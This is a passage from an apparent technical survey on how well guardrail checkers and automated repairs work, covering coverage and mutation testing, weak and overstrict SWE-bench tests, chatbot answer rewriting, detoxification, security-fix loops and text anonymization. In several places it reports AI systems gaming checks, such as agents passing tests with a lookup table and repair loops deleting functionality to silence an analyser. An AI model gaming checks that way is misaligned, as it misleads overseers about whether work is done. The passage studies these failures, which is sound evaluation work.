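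Zhao and colleagues found that deliberate exploits of this kind were rare. These exploits are also easier to detect, since almost any new test would have exposed the lookup table. A new test of a single feature might well have missed the fault in the database program, because each feature worked on its own. A new check of a rewritten chatbot answer has the same limitation if it covers one requirement at a time. The answer may state the employee's eligibility and notice period correctly but give the wrong application deadline for the date her leave starts.

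## Measuring what a checker misses

The number of bad answers that get past a guardrail depends partly on the chance *f* that its checker passes a bad answer and the chance *s* that it passes a good one. A developer can't estimate either from the guardrail's logs, because a bad answer that passes leaves the same record as a good one. To estimate them, the developer has to try the checker on answers already known to be good or bad. Programmers have the same problem with test suites, and they have worked for half a century on ways to measure how much a suite misses.

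### Running a line and checking it

In 1975, the computer scientists John Goodenough and Susan Gerhart worked out when passing a test suite proves a program correct. They called a method of choosing tests reliable if every program passes either all of the suites the method allows or none of them. They called it valid if every faulty program fails at least one of those suites. If a method is both reliable and valid, a program that passes any one of its suites is correct. Trying every possible input meets this standard, but most programs have far too many inputs, so testers use weaker measures.

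The most common measure is coverage, the share of a program's lines that run during the tests. Here is a program for the eligibility rule in the parental-leave example:

```
if fullTime and months >= 12:
    return "eligible"
return "not eligible"
```

Suppose it has two tests. One checks that a full-time employee with 24 months' service is eligible, and the other checks that a part-time employee with 2 months' service is not. Together they run every line, so coverage is 100%.

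Low coverage is a clear warning, because a test can't catch a fault in code it never runs. High coverage is much weaker evidence that the tests are good. The two tests would still have 100% coverage if they ran the program and ignored its answers. The libtiff tests that checked only the exit code came close to doing this.

Even a test that checks the answer does so for only one input. *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from SWE-bench Verified. The task involved passing a database password to another program through a setting that accepts only text, so the developers' fix first converted the password to text. The benchmark's test used the password "secret", which is already text, so 25 patches without the conversion passed even though the test ran the faulty line and checked its result.

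### Planting faults

Mutation testing measures more directly what a suite would catch. A tester makes many copies of a program, plants one small fault in each, and counts how many of these copies, called mutants, fail at least one test. Here are five mutants of the eligibility program:

| Planted fault | Do the two tests catch it? | A test that would |
|---|---|---|
| "and" becomes "or" | No | Full-time, 11 months: not eligible |
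| ">= 12" becomes "> 12" | No | Full-time, 12 months: eligible |
| "12" becomes "6" | No | Full-time, 11 months: not eligible |
| The full-time condition is missing | No | Part-time, 24 months: not eligible |
| The first answer becomes "not eligible" | Yes | – |

The suite with 100% coverage catches one fault in five, and three more tests would catch them all.

The idea goes back to a 1978 paper by Richard DeMillo, Richard Lipton and Frederick Sayward. It assumes that small planted faults can stand in for real ones, and they gave two reasons for this. First, competent programmers write programs that are nearly right, so real faults tend to be small. Second, tests sensitive enough to catch all the simple faults will also catch most of the complicated ones, which they called the coupling effect. The evidence for the assumption is fairly good in software. *SWEPatchTest* (Lu, Wang and colleagues,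 2026) cites work by René Just and others showing that test suites that catch more mutants also tend to catch more real faults, though some real faults resemble no mutant that the usual tools produce.

Some mutants aren't faulty. If months are whole numbers, changing ">= 12" to "> 11" makes no difference, so no test should fail. These equivalent mutants are useful for finding tests that are too strict, because a suite that rejects one would also reject a correct program written slightly differently. Testers usually treat them as a nuisance and leave them out of the count.

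Yu, Cao and colleagues used both kinds of mutant to strengthen the tests of SWE-bench Verified. A language model wrote variants of each reference solution, and three models voted on whether each variant still did the same thing. A model then wrote tests to catch faulty variants that had passed and loosened tests that had rejected equivalent ones. They also compared coverage with mutation. An initial set of new tests exposed at least one previously accepted patch in 190 of the 500 tasks. Adding tests for lines that had not run raised this to 198, and adding tests based on mutants raised it to 251.

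### Ten faults and five rewordings

The same method works for a guardrail's checker. In the leave example, the correct answer (a) is "You are eligible. Apply at least 30 days before your leave starts." Suppose the company has since added the missing variable, noticeDays, and a rule that it must be at least 30. To find out what the checker still misses, it makes ten faulty variants of (a) and five valid rewordings.

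It uses two versions of the checker. One flags only contradictions, where `eligible` is false or `noticeDays` is below 30. The other also flags gaps, where either value is missing. The translations in the table are invented, but the verdicts follow from them.

| Variant | eligible | noticeDays | Contradictions only | Contradictions and gaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Faulty** | | | | |
| "You are not eligible" | false | 30 | Flagged | Flagged |
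| "at least 3 days before" | true | 3 | Flagged | Flagged |
| "the day before" | true | 1 | Flagged | Flagged |
| "about two weeks before" | true | 14 | Flagged | Flagged |
| "Apply once your leave has started" | true | – | Passed | Flagged |
| Sentence about notice deleted | true | – | Passed | Flagged |
| "Eligibility depends on policy. Please ask HR." | – | – | Passed | Flagged |
| "at most 30 days before" | true | 30 | Passed | Passed |
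| "at least 30 days after your leave starts" | true | 30 | Passed | Passed |
| "You are eligible, like everyone with 12 months' service" | true | 30 | Passed | Passed |
| **Valid** | | | | |
| "Yes, you qualify. Apply 30 days or more before your leave starts." | true | 30 | Passed | Passed |
| "With two years' full-time service, you can take the leave. Give at least 30 days' notice." | true | 30 | Passed | Passed |
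| "You are eligible. Apply a minimum of 30 days ahead." | true | 30 | Passed | Passed |
| "You are eligible. Apply by the thirtieth day before your leave." | true | – | Passed | Flagged |
| "Nothing stops you from taking the leave. Apply at least 30 days ahead." | false | 30 | Flagged | Flagged |

The lenient version catches 4 of the 10 faults (40%) and accepts 4 of the 5 valid answers (80%). The strict version catches 70% of the faults and accepts 60% of the valid answers. In the earlier formula, *f* falls from 0.6 to 0.3 and *s* from 0.8 to 0.6, so *f*/*s* falls from 0.75 to 0.5. If half the rewriter's drafts are good, the share of bad answers among those that pass falls from 43% to 33%, but the share of drafts that pass also falls, from 70% to 45%.

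With so few variants, one verdict changes the rates by 10 or 20 percentage points, so the list of misses is more useful than the rates. Three faults pass both versions. Two pass because the translation keeps the number 30 but loses "at most" or "after". The third passes because no variable represents the false claim about everyone else.

The rates estimate *f* and *s* only if the variants resemble the rewriter's real output. Mutation testing relies on the same kind of assumption, which is much less secure here than in software. A rewriter under pressure to pass may produce something fluent and vague, or invent a premise, but it doesn't usually mistype a number. A checker that catches every altered digit could therefore miss the other two faults. Nobody has shown that anything like the coupling effect holds for prose. It would be safer to take many of the faults from real rewrites that a human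 reviewer has rejected.

Testers should also draw the faults from the handbook, not from the checker's own list of variables. Before the company added noticeDays, a tester who planted faults only in the checker's variables would never have discovered that the notice period was missing. *Specification-Based Testing of Large Language Models* (2026) takes a similar approach to models. Its method, LEST, uses the safety claims in a model's documentation to decide which prompts to test and whether the model should refuse them.

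### Same meaning, same verdict

A tester who doesn't know the right verdict may still know how two verdicts should be related. For example, if two answers mean the same thing, the checker should pass both or flag both. Testing such relations is called metamorphic testing. *From Untestable to Testable* (2026) describes about 560,000 such tests of GPT-4, LLaMA 3 and Hermes 2, based on 36 relations. The results were mixed, partly because a paraphrase can accidentally change the meaning and partly because someone has to decide whether two outputs are "the same". Comparing outputs is easy when a checker only passes or flags, but a person should still check that the paraphrases keep the original meaning.

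*Style Over Substance* (2026) applies the method to models that judge whether a chatbot's reply is unsafe. The researchers left each reply unchanged but added a wrapper, extra text that should not affect the verdict. They counted how many of a judge's correct verdicts changed, and found that some wrappers did change them. Because some judges give different verdicts on the same text, the researchers had those judges score each original reply three times. They treated a change rate as meaningful only if it was clearly higher than the rate at which the judge's repeated verdicts differed. Tests of a guardrail that uses a language model as its checker should include the same comparison.

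However, a consistent checker can still be inaccurate. One with no variable for notice periods would give the same wrong verdict to every rewording of "apply the day before".

### Benchmarks with weak tests

Program repair benchmarks offer the best evidence of what happens when people test a widely used checker. *UTBoost* (Yu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) examined SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 tasks that overlaps with Verified. Some of the errors came from the benchmark's software for reading test logs to find out which tests passed, rather than from the tests themselves. When a log entry ran over two lines, the software could mistake a comment such as "Regression for #9362" for the name of a test. Correcting the log reader changed the verdict from pass to fail for 64 patches in Lite and 79 in Verified.

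The researchers then had GPT-4o write extra tests, and reviewed by hand any test that gave different results for a patch and the developers' solution. They found 23 tasks in Lite and 26 in Verified with inadequate tests. One task required a curve-fitting function to handle missing data. The original test left out values in both columns, so a patch could pass it and still stop with an error when only one column had a gap. On the tasks with inadequate tests, the new tests caught 170 of the 599 patches that had passed the original tests in Lite (28%) and 92 of 584 in Verified (16%). These rates don't apply to the benchmarks as a whole, because they cover only those tasks.

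The 93 software developers OpenAI had hired to screen the tasks for Verified missed all 26. Gaps in a test suite are hard to notice just by reading it.

The UTBoost tests rejected only 105 of 11,041 passing patches from the top 30 agents. The strengthened tests from Yu, Cao and colleagues, mentioned earlier, rejected 2,184 of them. The leading agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, which moved it from first place to fifth. The average fall was similar on a sample from SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark, so difficult tasks don't necessarily come with thorough tests.

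But some of the new tests were too strict. The researchers inspected all 500 tasks and found 53 whose new tests depended on details of the reference solution. They corrected those tests before reporting the 2,184 rejections. Leaving out those 53 tasks reduces the rejections to 1,683. The paper calls the share of tasks with a faulty new test, 10.6%, a false-negative rate. But as Wu and colleagues point out, this is not the share of correct patches that the tests rejected, which nobody measured. The researchers classified the errors in only 100 of the rejected patches, so the evidence doesn't show that all 2,184 were incorrect.

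### Benchmarks with tests that are too strict

OpenAI looked for the opposite error, tests that reject correct solutions, in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). It ran its model o3 on the benchmark 64 times, selected 138 tasks that o3 did not solve consistently, and had at least six experienced engineers review each one. They found serious problems in 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the tasks, the tests required details that a correct solution did not need. One test, for example, imported a function called `get_annotation`, which the task description did not mention, so a patch that used any other name failed. In 18.8%, the tests checked for features that were not in the description. One description covered a single bug in a mathematical function, but the tests came from a change that fixed three bugs.

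The 59.4% figure applies only to tasks that o3 often failed, and tests that reject correct solutions are an obvious reason for failing. It amounts to about 82 tasks, or 16% of the benchmark, and the audit did not estimate how many of the 362 tasks outside this group had problems. Selecting tasks this way also makes it harder to find tests that are too weak, since a model will seem to solve a task every time if its tests accept almost anything.

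OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro instead, and later withdrew the recommendation. In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, AI agents and a researcher judged 200 of Pro's 731 tasks (27%) broken, and engineers in a separate review judged 249 (34%) broken. The engineers named weak tests as the main problem in 9.4% of tasks, compared with 4.1% in the first review. The benchmark's tests also rejected some correct patches, as well as accepting some incomplete ones.

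### Measuring both errors together

Lu and colleagues measured both errors at once. They collected 27,749 correct patches and 54,830 incorrect ones for 619 programming tasks. Coding agents wrote most of the patches, so the faults were ones that agents actually make. They then asked current models to write tests for each task and ran those tests on all the patches.

The usual standard for a generated test suite is that it fails on the buggy program and passes on the developers' solution. GPT-5.6 Sol's tests met this standard on 59.29% of the tasks. They also accepted every correct patch and rejected every incorrect one on only 9.21% of the tasks, and no other model did better.

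| Model that wrote the tests | Incorrect patches rejected | Correct patches accepted | Tasks with every verdict right |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 88.6% | 50.2% | 9.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 85.9% | 66.8% | 7.1% |
| Kimi K3 | 80.2% | 40.6% | 6.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 74.1% | 76.5% | 5.5% |

The last column makes the tests look worse than they are. A task has about 133 patches on average, so a suite that had a 99% chance of judging each patch correctly, independently of the others, would get every verdict right on only about a quarter of the tasks. The middle columns are more useful for choosing a checker. GPT-5.6 Sol's tests rejected the most incorrect patches, but they also rejected or failed to judge half of the correct ones. Claude Opus 5's tests accepted many more correct patches and rejected only slightly fewer incorrect ones. Kimi K3's tests accepted fewer correct patches than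 Claude Opus 5's and also rejected fewer incorrect ones, so a checker that rejects more correct work doesn't necessarily catch more faults.

GPT-5.6 Sol's test suite for a bug in the Caddy web server made both errors. Caddy failed to start when its default setting listed several network addresses. The suite ignored the order of the addresses, which the official tests check, so it accepted a patch that they reject. It also required an error message when the setting was empty, which the official tests do not, so it rejected a patch that they accept. The bug report mentioned neither point, so it is debatable whether the first patch was wrong. Throughout the study, "correct" and "incorrect" mean only that a patch passed or failed the official tests. More than half of the tasks come from SWE-bench Pro, although Lu and colleagues first removed those whose tests looked weak or too specific.

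When tests decide which patches to keep, they can throw out most of the correct ones. Wu and colleagues describe an experiment from SWT-Bench, another benchmark for generated tests, in which 47.8% of the patches that survived filtering were correct, but the filter had rejected 80% of the correct patches.

### Checks made from the faulty version

Adding tests while a tool is still searching for a repair influences which patch it produces, rather than only filtering patches afterwards. Yu and colleagues tried this with a method called UnsatGuided, giving the Java repair tool Nopol extra tests generated by a program called EvoSuite.

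EvoSuite cannot determine what a program should do, so it treats the program's current behavior as correct. This is harmless for most inputs. But the faulty function subtracts when the first number is 10, so EvoSuite would generate a test requiring 10 plus 8 to equal 2, which a patch could pass only by preserving the bug.

UnsatGuided adds the generated tests one at a time and runs Nopol again after each. If Nopol can no longer find a patch, UnsatGuided discards the new test because it probably contradicts the tests written by people. For example, if the developers had written a test for 10 plus 8, UnsatGuided would discard the generated test that requires the answer 2. It can't detect a bad test for an input whose output the developers' tests don't constrain.

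The researchers tried the method on 224 real bugs. The extra tests reduced the damage in 16 of the 19 cases where Nopol's original patch had broken something that used to work. They did little for patches that had fixed only part of the bug, where Wu and colleagues count two cases that improved and two that got worse. *Test Case Generation for Program Repair* (Yu, Martinez and colleagues, 2017), an earlier version of the study, also found that generated tests often changed the patch but seldom turned a wrong one into a correct one.

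A guardrail that compares each rewrite with the flagged draft has the same weakness. The comparison can reveal lost content, such as a missing sentence about when to apply. But it can't show what the correction should be, and rewarding similarity to the draft also rewards keeping its mistake. If the draft contains the false claim that the employee is not eligible, the most similar rewrite will repeat it.

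## Rewriting for safety: measured gains and losses

Most of the repair rates so far come from software. For chatbot answers, the most direct comparison of designs is the RAIL Guard study by Verma and colleagues, who work for the company that makes the tool. Research on toning down abusive text adds human ratings, and research on fixing insecure code adds programs that can be run, both of which that study lacks.

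### RAIL Guard's three repair methods

Four models answered 1,200 prompts about healthcare, finance, law, education, customer support and programming, which gave 4,276 usable answers. An automatic evaluator scored each answer from 0 to 10 on fairness, safety, reliability, transparency, privacy, accountability, inclusivity and user impact, which includes helpfulness. The 426 answers (10.0%) with an overall score below 7.0 failed.

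Verma and colleagues then tried three methods on all 426 failures, with up to three attempts each. The first was blind retrying. In the second, a separate safety-tuned model rewrote the answer using the evaluator's feedback. In the third, the original model revised its own answer using the same kind of feedback. Another model, GPT-5.2, rated usefulness from 1 to 5.

| Method | Passed on all eight dimensions | Passed on five dimensions | Mean final score | Usefulness |
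|---|---|---|---|---|
| No repair | 0% | – | – | 4.70 |
| Blind retry | 49.1% | 79.8% | 6.72 | 4.74 |
| Separate safety model | 96.9% | 96.9% | 7.24 | 3.65 |
| Same model with feedback | 60.3% | 86.6% | 6.71 | 4.78 |

The five-dimension column leaves out transparency, accountability and inclusivity, on which more than 80% of all answers failed. Verma and colleagues call these three dimensions structural, meaning that rewriting can't fix them, and call the other five fixable.

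The separate model's 96.9% is weaker evidence than it looks, because the evaluator that wrote the feedback also decided whether the rewrite passed. The usefulness scores suggest that this matters. Verma and colleagues report that all five fixable dimensions, including user impact, improved under every method. The evaluator therefore rated the separate model's answers as more helpful than the originals, while GPT-5.2 rated them more than a point less useful. No human rated the repairs. GPT-5.2 had no part in making them, though it is not an ideal judge because it also wrote some of the answers.

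The rewrites also passed only narrowly. Their mean score was 7.24, below the 7.45 average for all the original answers. The loss of usefulness may have come from the choice of model as much as from the method, because the safety model was built on an open-weight model and its rewrites replaced answers from stronger commercial models.

Feedback to the original model did not appear to reduce usefulness, but it also achieved less. It beat blind retrying by 11 percentage points on all eight dimensions and by 7 on the five fixable ones. The paper's abstract cites a p-value of 0.177 for "no significant utility loss", but that test compares feedback with blind retrying, not with the original answers. Feedback also made 21 answers worse, which is 12.4% of the 169 that never passed (the rate the paper gives) and 4.9% of all 426.

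It is also unclear how many of the 426 answers needed repair. Only 0.9% of all answers failed on safety, whereas 93.0% failed on transparency, which includes citing sources. Programming accounted for 175 of the 426 failures. A short program with no citations may be just what the user wanted, so rewriting it may be unnecessary.

### Blocked tool calls and revised plans

The study's other experiment tested agents that could use tools such as a payment system or a file store. Its standard of success was better, because three people had agreed on safety labels for the 400 scenarios. Each of the four models ran every scenario under four conditions.

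| Guardrail | Runs with an unsafe tool call |
|---|---|
| None | 10.6% |
| Check the agent's text | 8.1% |
| Check each tool call before it runs | 7.7% |
| Check each call and let the agent revise its plan | 7.1% |

The fall from 10.6% to 7.1% is statistically significant, but most of it came from blocking. Letting the agent revise its plan contributed only 0.6 points, which could easily be chance (p = 0.614).

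None of the 31 revised plans switched to a different unsafe call. That is encouraging, but if the true rate were 9%, a sample of 31 would still contain no such switches about one time in twenty. About 114 unsafe calls remained under the last condition. At most 31 of them could have followed a revision, so the evaluator must have failed to block most of them.

The guardrail did not seem to stop agents from finishing legitimate tasks. The completion rate was stable across conditions, but Verma and colleagues report it as 70–71% in their text and 34–38% in a chart.

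### Taking the abuse out of a sentence

Detoxification means rewriting abusive text to remove the abuse but keep the meaning. Researchers usually score the result with a toxicity classifier and a measure of similarity to the original.

These classifiers flag some people's harmless writing more often than others'. The review *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) describes a 2019 study by Sap and others in which models were up to twice as likely to label tweets as offensive if they were in African American English. The human labels in the training data had the same bias, which shrank when annotators knew a tweet's likely dialect.

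The problem persists in some newer filters. *Not Safe for All* (2026) reports that one filter for image-generation prompts flagged 15.6% of harmless prompts in standard American English and 32.4% of the same prompts in African American English. A guardrail that rewrote everything this filter flagged would needlessly change about twice as many of the African American English prompts. Its rewrites of those prompts may also be worse. *Analyzing Bias in False Refusal Behavior of Large Language Models* (2026) cites a 2021 study by Xu and others that found detoxification systems performed poorly on African American English and other minority dialects.

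Automatic scores can also put the wrong system first. *GemDetox at TextDetox CLEF 2025* (2025) describes a system that came first in several languages of a detoxification contest but dropped to third when the organisers rescored the entries with a model trained on human preferences.

In *When Does Span-Guided Detoxification Help?*, Park (2026) had 31 people compare two ways of rewriting offensive sentences. A small model, Qwen2.5-7B, rewrote 60 sentences each way. Park marked the harmful words and told the model to change only those for the narrow rewrite, but let it change the whole sentence for the broad one. Every rater compared all 60 pairs without knowing which rewrite was which.

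The broad rewrite won for 39 sentences and the narrow one for 15, with no clear winner for 6. Among the 30 sentences Park had classed as milder, the broad rewrite won 26 to 1. Among the 30 stronger ones, the narrow rewrite won 14 to 13. Park warns that these two classes are rough and unvalidated.

Three of the sentences show what went wrong:

| Original | Narrow rewrite | Broad rewrite | Raters preferred |
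|---|---|---|---|
| Calls someone a waste of space, with an expletive | "You're a waste of space." | "You don't seem to be contributing much right now." | Broad, 25 to 4 |
| Calls someone a liar and a fraud | Says the person is "not being entirely honest" | Suggests a misunderstanding and offers to clear it up | Narrow, 23 to 8 |
| "That was a dumb comment—think before you speak." | "That was a thoughtful comment—think before you speak." | "Next time, consider your words more carefully." | Broad, 26 to 4 |

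In the first row, the narrow rewrite removes the swearing but keeps the insult, which is a residual violation. In the second, the broad rewrite loses the accusation. In the third, the narrow rewrite changes one word and turns criticism into praise. The raters' reasons fit these examples. Their most common reason was that the narrow rewrite had left too much harm when they chose the broad one (36.0%), and that the broad rewrite had changed too much when they chose the narrow one (41.7%).

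Park also combined the two usual automatic measures into one score:

*Q* = λ × (fall in toxicity) + (1 − λ) × (similarity to the original).

The weight λ ranges from 0, where only similarity counts, to 1, where only toxicity counts. On the 30 sentences that Park scored this way, the narrow rewrite won 86.7% of the comparisons at λ = 0 and 23.3% at λ = 1, so a developer could make either method look better by choosing λ. Two language models used as judges, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, favoured broad rewrites overall, as people did, but on individual sentences they agreed with the raters about as often as chance would predict.

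In *AraDetox* (2026), three native Arabic speakers judged GPT and Gemini models' rewrites of Arabic posts and found that 86% to 93% preserved the original meaning.

Abuse that contains no rude words is harder to remove. *ylmmcl at Multilingual Text Detoxification 2025* (2025) describes a rewriter that handled swearing well but often failed on sarcasm and stereotypes. Given a sexual demand, it replaced a slang word for a body part with the standard one but kept the demand. Training a rewriter on both toxicity and meaning does not necessarily solve this. *Text Detoxification* (2025) reports better results than human-written references on several benchmarks, but acknowledges that its rewriter handles implicit toxicity poorly, mainly because the training data had few examples of it.

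### A toxicity score in charge of every repair

Hsu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *FORGE*, repair the model instead of its answers, and a toxicity classifier controls each step. The classifier scores a sentence as the model writes it. When the score exceeds 0.1, FORGE removes each of the last five tokens in turn to see which one contributes most. It then tries up to 30 likely alternatives in that position and edits the model's weights so that an acceptable one outranks the toxic ones. The model writes the sentence again, and FORGE keeps the edit only if

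φ(new sentence) ≤ φ(old sentence) + 0.02,

where φ is the toxicity score, from 0 to 1. This rule is a weak guarantee. FORGE allows up to 15 repairs per sample, so the score could in theory rise by 0.30 in total, and the guarantee covers only the samples used for repair.

The measured results were much better than the guarantee. On 1,886 new prompts concerning gender and sex, average toxicity fell by 70.5% to 93.7% across five models. But the same kind of toxicity classifier both guided the repairs and scored the results. That classifier, Detoxify, learned mostly from explicit abuse, according to *IF-GUIDE* (2025). A repaired model could therefore replace insults with subtler stereotypes and still get a good score. Hsu and colleagues report no human ratings that would show whether this happened.

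They also report a large fall in bias, but this is not independent evidence. They define bias as

*B* = Σ |*T̄* − *T*ᵍ|,

where *T*ᵍ is the average toxicity of the model's sentences about group *g*, and *T̄* is the average over all groups. If toxicity halves for every group, *B* halves too, even though the groups' relative treatment is the same.

A toxicity score alone can be very misleading. Ordinary fine-tuning of Llama-3.2-1B, one of the comparison methods, scored best on toxicity, reducing it by 96.9%, compared with 88.0% and 87.3% for the two versions of FORGE. But the fine-tuned model had almost lost the ability to write. Its perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text, rose by more than 7,000%, compared with about 20% with FORGE.

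### Security fixes that break the program

When the goal is secure code, the checker is usually a static analyser, a program that reads code without running it and flags patterns that often cause security holes.

PromSec is a repair loop that rewrites code until an analyser called Bandit finds nothing wrong. *How Secure is Secure Code Generation?* (Tessa, Olatunji and colleagues, 2026) checked its output with a second analyser, CodeQL, and with tests of security and function. CodeQL rated 98.5% of the programs secure, but 60.0% did not work, and only 13.3% passed both kinds of test. CodeQL was a held-out check because PromSec's loop did not use it, but like Bandit it looked only for insecure patterns, which a broken program may not contain.

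Dai, Xu and Tao (2025), in *A Comprehensive Study of LLM Secure Code Generation*, inspected 63 cases in which PromSec had turned a working but insecure program into one that raised no alarms and no longer worked. In 92% of them, PromSec had simply removed the insecure code, much as Kali passed software tests by deleting functionality. Three other methods, which train or steer the model instead of repairing its code, had removed code in 60% to 75% of such cases.

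The checkers were inaccurate. In a sample that Dai and colleagues reviewed by hand, CodeQL missed 19 of 21 insecure programs. Llama 3.3, used as a judge, flagged all 21 insecure programs but also all 21 secure ones.

Those experiments used older models, but Lunghi, Djire and colleagues (2026), in *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation*, tested a newer one, DeepSeek-V4.1-flash, alongside two Qwen2.5 models. They compared four ways of giving a model the analyser's warnings on the RiskyPy benchmark. The share of working programs without warnings increased significantly in all 12 combinations of method and model. When a separate judge decided whether the programs were secure, only 2 of the 12 gains were significant, both with DeepSeek.

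One of those two came from Steering, a method that stops the model when the analyser flags a line, deletes the code from that line on, and adds the warning to the prompt. It raised the share of programs that were both secure and working from 52.5% to 64.4%, even though the share that worked fell from 96.3% to 82.2%. Self-Refine, in which the model criticises its own code without an analyser, reached 63.5%. The judge was a language model. Security is hard even for people to judge, and two experts who labelled 50 of the programs agreed on only 33.

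Lunghi and colleagues also traced what happened after each kind of warning that interrupted Steering, across three benchmarks:

| Outcome | DeepSeek-V4.1-flash | Qwen2.5-72B |
|---|---|---|
| Program now secure and working | 64 (18.1%) | 15 (4.7%) |
| Working program broken | 32 (9.0%) | 51 (15.9%) |
| Warning gone, program still insecure | 28 (7.9%) | 20 (6.2%) |
| Warning still there, or program secure from the start | 220 (62.1%) | 204 (63.8%) |
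| Program broken from the start | 10 (2.8%) | 30 (9.4%) |

The second row shows lost content, and the third shows mostly residual violations, though some of those programs may have had a security hole unrelated to the warning.

Some of the damage came from false alarms. One benchmark runs each web application in a container and requires it to accept outside connections, a setting the analyser flags as risky. Although the models were prompted to put the task ahead of the warning, they removed the required setting in 79 of 83 cases where the application had worked. Neither users nor attackers could then reach the application. With DeepSeek, the share of applications successfully attacked fell from 32.1% to 22.2%, while the share that worked fell from 65.9% to 48.0%.

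The table probably understates this damage. Only 38 cases involving that setting count as broken across all three models, apparently because an application that was already secure goes in the fourth row even if the change broke it.

Repairs that keep a program working can still leave the security hole open. A common way to test a security patch is to repeat the original attack. *Root-Cause-Driven Automated Vulnerability Repair* (2026) warns that a patch can pass such tests and still let attackers reach the same flaw by another route. *P2Patch* (2026) describes a system that looks for those routes. In 41% of runs on 101 known vulnerabilities, the system got past patches that had already been accepted. Using the successful attacks to improve the patches helped, but did not close every route.

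### Which designs lost content and which left violations

| Design | Main fault | Best evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Separate safety model rewrites the answer | Lost content, probably | Usefulness scores from another model |
| Same model revises its answer with feedback | Many answers still flagged; residual violations unknown | The guardrail's own evaluator |
| Agent revises a blocked plan | Unsafe calls that the checker missed | Scenarios labelled by people |
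| Rewriter changes only the offensive words | Residual violations, sometimes reversed meaning | 31 human raters |
| Rewriter changes the whole sentence | Lost content | The same raters |
| Loop rewrites code until the analyser is silent | Lost content | Tests of function and security |
| Analyser interrupts the model as it writes code | Both, depending on the model and the warning | Tests, attacks and a judging model |
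| Security patch tested against the original attack | Residual violations | New attacks |

In general, rewriters with more freedom left fewer violations but lost more content. The trade-off was mildest where a safe substitute already existed. For example, one of the analyser's rules requires a safer version of a standard component that reads XML files, which is a simple swap. With DeepSeek, Steering fixed 30 programs flagged under that rule and broke 2.

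When flagged code had no simple replacement, the result depended on the model. Another rule flags `eval`, which runs any text as code, and removing it often means reorganising the program. DeepSeek fixed 21 of 33 `eval` cases and broke none, while Qwen2.5-72B fixed 2 of 63 and broke 23.

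## Removing personal data and correcting facts

An attack can show that a patched program still has a security hole after the analyser stops reporting one. Testers can also assess two other common repairs without relying on the checker that guided them. They can try to work out who a text is about after a guardrail removes personal data, and compare a text with a trusted source after a guardrail corrects its facts.

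### A passage without names

Here is an invented interview after a redactor has blanked out every name and date:

> I have run the only bakery on the island since DATE, when my husband NAME drowned in the regatta. I started drinking that winter. I have told nobody except Dr NAME.

Every identifier is gone, but anyone on the island can still tell who is speaking, and now also knows that she drinks. A stranger could search the web for a drowning at an island regatta and might find her name in a local newspaper. Even a reader who never finds her name learns that she lost her husband and runs a bakery.

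The goal is therefore broader than removing names. As Oh, Kim and colleagues point out in *Subject-level Inference for Realistic Text Anonymization Evaluation* (2026), EU data protection law covers any information about an identifiable person. But a redactor has no complete list of what makes a person identifiable. *What Does it Mean for a Language Model to Preserve Privacy?* (2022) argues that no specification could define what a program should redact from free text, because whether a detail is private depends on its context.

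A more careful rewrite might be "I run a small food business. After a death in the family I started drinking, and I have told nobody except my doctor." This keeps the link between grief and drinking that a researcher on alcohol would need, but it removes the mention of the island, so it would not suit research on rural isolation.

### Matching records to people

*A False Sense of Privacy* (Xin, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2025) simulated an attacker who already knows a little about somebody. The records were patient profiles from medical exam questions (MedQA) and real ChatGPT conversations (WildChat). A language model split each original record into single claims. The attacker received three randomly chosen, reworded claims and used a search program to find the cleaned record that matched them best. The language model then scored how much of the original information that record still revealed.

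To measure usefulness, the researchers had a model answer the exam questions using the cleaned profiles.

| Cleaning method | Information leaked, MedQA | Information leaked, WildChat | Exam questions answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85% | 85% | 69% |
| Microsoft's Azure redactor | 74% | 74% | 67% |
| GPT-4o removes personal details, then paraphrases | 67% | 62% | 67% |
| A trained model replaces revealing phrases | 45% | 71% | 62% |
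| GPT-4o rewrites in rounds, guided by an attacker | 47% | 54% | 62% |
| Synthetic records with differential privacy | 10% | 12% | 42% |

The study's headline result is that the attack still recovered 74% from records processed by the Azure redactor. It recovered only 85% from untouched records (first row), partly because it sometimes picked the wrong record, so the redactor reduced the leak by 11 percentage points. The exam profiles probably contained few names, which would have left the redactor little to remove.

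A common alternative is to measure how many words the cleaned and original records share. By that measure, the untouched exam profiles scored 0.71 out of 1 for privacy, and the redacted ones scored 0.73. A company relying on this measure would have thought the records fairly private even before cleaning.

Differential privacy, in the last row, adds random noise while a model learns from the records, so that no single record has much influence on the synthetic ones it writes. This nearly stopped the leak, but the model answered fewer exam questions correctly with the synthetic profiles than with no profile, when it got 44% right.

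### Putting an attacker in the loop

*Language Models are Advanced Anonymizers* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2024) describes a method that anonymizes text by rewriting it in rounds. In each round, one model checks the text by trying to infer personal attributes from it, as an attacker would, and a second model rewrites the passages that revealed them.

Checking whether an attacker can infer personal details from a text is much closer to the goal than checking for names. In one of the study's examples, a commenter describes walking over to see the "left shark thing" live after their final exams. The comment names no place, so a name detector finds nothing to remove. But a model can infer that the commenter lived in Glendale, where a dancer in a shark costume became famous at the 2015 Super Bowl.

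The researchers tested the method on 426 profiles of Reddit users, with up to eight attributes each, such as age, income and location. GPT-4 correctly inferred 86.7% of the labelled attributes from the original comments and 66.3% after Azure's redaction. It inferred 45.3% after three rounds of the adversarial method and 41.6% after five. Without the attacker's feedback, GPT-4 protected the text less in five rounds than it did in two rounds with feedback.

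In a study with 50 participants, the adversarial rewrites also scored higher than Azure for readability (0.89 out of 1 versus 0.38) and for keeping the meaning (0.73 versus 0.47). However, the meaning score fell with each round, from 0.79 after the first to 0.67 after the third.

Some of the remaining correct guesses are not really leaks. If somebody writes about which lipstick to wear, a model will guess the author is a woman, even after the rewriter has removed every direct clue. The method hid precise facts much better than broad ones. After three rounds, GPT-4 guessed 1.3% of cities correctly but 46.1% of countries.

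GPT-4 was the attacker in both the loop and the final test, so these results alone could reflect overfitting to one model. Later studies tried the method against other attackers and on other kinds of text.

### Longer texts and other people

A text can reveal facts about people other than its author. Oh and colleagues measured protection for everyone in a document:

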